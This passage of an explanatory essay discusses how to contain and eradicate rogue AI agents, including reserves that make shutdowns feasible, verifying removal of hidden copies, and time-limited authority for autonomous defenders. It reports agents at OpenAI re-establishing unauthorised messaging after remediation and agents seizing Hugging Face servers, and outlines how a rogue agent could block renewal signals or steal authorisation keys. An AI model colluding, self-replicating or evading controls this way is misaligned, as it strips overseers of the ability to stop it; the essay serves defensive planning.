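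Vermeer's pessimism applies only to a country acting alone late in the crisis. He left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he expects to be better whenever people can identify the target. He also thinks planning with other countries beforehand could allow fast local responses in many places at once.

### Removing the last copy

Containing a rogue agent without eradicating it only postpones the problem. If one copy in 1,000 survived and the number of copies doubled every four days, the agent would be back to its old size in 40 days. Gruetzemacher warns that an agent returning from a dormant copy would also have information about why its first attempt had failed.

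OpenAI experienced something similar on a small scale. On 5 and 6 July its staff took the compromised service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had used. The tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents had found a new way to exchange messages. These agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier unauthorised messages were available, so the model itself may have had a tendency to cooperate in this way. Repairing the service could not remove such a tendency.

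It is difficult to verify that every copy of a rogue agent has been removed, because a machine with a hidden copy looks much like a clean one. Random checks are useful for finding a large infection but cannot prove that no copies remain. If inspectors check 300 machines at random and find nothing, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all machines are infected. On a network of 100,000 machines, almost 1,000 could still be infected.

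A more reliable method is to erase every machine and reinstall its software from a clean source, which people can do by following a checklist. If that is not enough, Gruetzemacher notes that either replacing the network and computing equipment or leaving some restrictions in place indefinitely would bring nearly complete confidence. An autonomous hunter would be most useful where nobody can reinstall everything, such as on millions of household devices, but someone would have to verify that the hunter had finished the job and removed itself.

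### Reserves that make a shutdown possible

Reserves of food and power make leaders readier to order a drastic shutdown, and a simple rule shows how much difference they can make. Leaders should order one when

p × D > C

where p is the probability that the agent will cause a disaster if they do nothing, D is the harm that the shutdown would prevent and C is the harm that it would cause. Suppose the disaster would kill a million people. In an unprepared country, a long shutdown of power and networks might kill 200,000, so leaders should wait until they are more than 20 per cent sure that the disaster is coming. If reserves of food and medicine, and hospitals and waterworks that can run on local islands of the grid, cut the toll to 20,000, they can act at 2 per cent.

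The lower threshold also saves time. If investigators start out 1.25 per cent sure and their confidence doubles every six hours, the prepared country's leaders can act after about 4 hours, while the unprepared country's leaders have to wait 24. In this example, stockpiles of food and insulin allow interdiction to start about 20 hours sooner, which might be a bigger gain than a faster AI could achieve.

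A shutdown still does harm when a country has prepared for it. If leaders always ordered one when the chance of disaster was exactly 2 per cent, 49 out of 50 shutdowns would be over threats that would never have become disasters. Even a prepared country should therefore try narrower measures first if it has time.

Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He knows of no government that has acted on their findings, however. He also lists medicines, electricity and, in cold countries, gas for heating. Participants in the RAND exercises asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care.

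Some of these preparations also help with interdiction. Emergency crews with radios that do not depend on the internet can keep hunting for copies of the agent after leaders have shut the internet down. Gruetzemacher wants large power stations to have physical shutdown controls that no software can override, and to require two people to authorise a restart. The same controls would let engineers cut off an agent's electricity and keep it from switching the power back on.

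### Speed against the risk of a second rogue agent

The speed of the July attack is the strongest evidence for an autonomous defender. The agents took 17,600 actions in four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Willison recounts that they went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to full control of several groups of its servers in under 13 hours. A security team that went home in the evening could have missed most of the escalation.

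An agent can also overwhelm human analysts by copying itself. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to decide what to do about each copy, 1,000 copies take 250 hours of work. Ten analysts would need 25 hours, during which the agent could make more copies.

The longest delays in 2026 arose because staff let a test continue, did not compare evidence with another company or took weeks to notify a victim. How quickly people could work at a keyboard explains little of what went wrong, and better rules would have helped more than a faster defender. These were also easy cases, because OpenAI could switch off its own computers, so they are poor evidence that humans could catch an agent that rents computers under false names in several countries.

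An autonomous defender would raise false alarms too, and it could delete harmless programs before anyone could object. If two countries released defenders, each country's defender might mistake the other's for a rogue agent, since both would enter computers without permission and resist removal. The resulting fight could move too fast for humans to supervise, which Gruetzemacher would class as an accidental loss of control.

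An AI agent released to hunt a rogue one might also go rogue itself. Suppose a real incident has a 5 per cent chance of ending in disaster, and releasing a hunter reduces this to 2 per cent. If the hunter has a 1 per cent chance of causing an equally bad disaster each time it is released, using it once against a real rogue agent is worthwhile. But if its owners also release it for nine false alarms, the ten releases carry a total risk of almost 10 per cent, which outweighs the reduction of 3 percentage points. The risk per release would have to be below about 0.3 per cent to justify this. A hunter is therefore much safer to keep in reserve than to run all the time, though a reserve takes longer to deploy.

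### Authority that expires

Defenders can get much of the speed with less risk by giving an AI narrow authority for a short time. They could divide authority as follows.

| Action | Who can order it | When the authority ends |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine on the owner's network | The AI, for up to 50 machines an hour | After an hour, unless a person renews it |
| Delete a suspected copy | A person, once the AI has saved the evidence | When the AI has dealt with the listed machines |
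| Enter somebody else's machine | The machine's owner or a court | On a date fixed in the permission |
| Cut off a data centre or region | Senior officials | When officials end the emergency |

With the limit of 50 machines, the AI can wrongly isolate at most 50 before someone has to check. It can isolate machines without approval because people can reverse an isolation, but it needs approval for deletions because they may be permanent. The hourly renewal resembles Gruetzemacher's proposal that robots should stop working unless hardware under human control regularly sends them a cryptographic authorisation.

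The AI's authority to take new actions should expire, but the barriers it has already put up should not. If an isolated machine reconnected automatically after an hour, a rogue agent would only have to wait. After an accidental overload, by contrast, the owner may want an automatic reset.

These limits give a rogue agent new targets. It could block the renewal message so that the defender stops working. Owners can reduce this danger by having the most important systems disconnect themselves when the defender stops responding. The agent could also steal the key that authorises renewal, a danger owners can reduce by requiring two people to approve each one. Owners also need enough staff to renew the defender's authority at night. Even then, an agent with 1,000 copies on the network could outpace a defender limited to 50 isolations an hour. Owners could let staff raise that limit in an emergency,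 but this would lead to more mistakes.

An agent is harder to stop when it runs on computers whose owners are abroad, unknown or unwilling to help. A hunter would have to break into those computers, but a network provider can often block their traffic from outside. Blocking takes less authority than breaking in, and it can follow a preset rule once a person has approved the list of addresses. The agent's copies would stay on the computers, so the provider would have to keep blocking the traffic until someone with lawful access could remove the copies.
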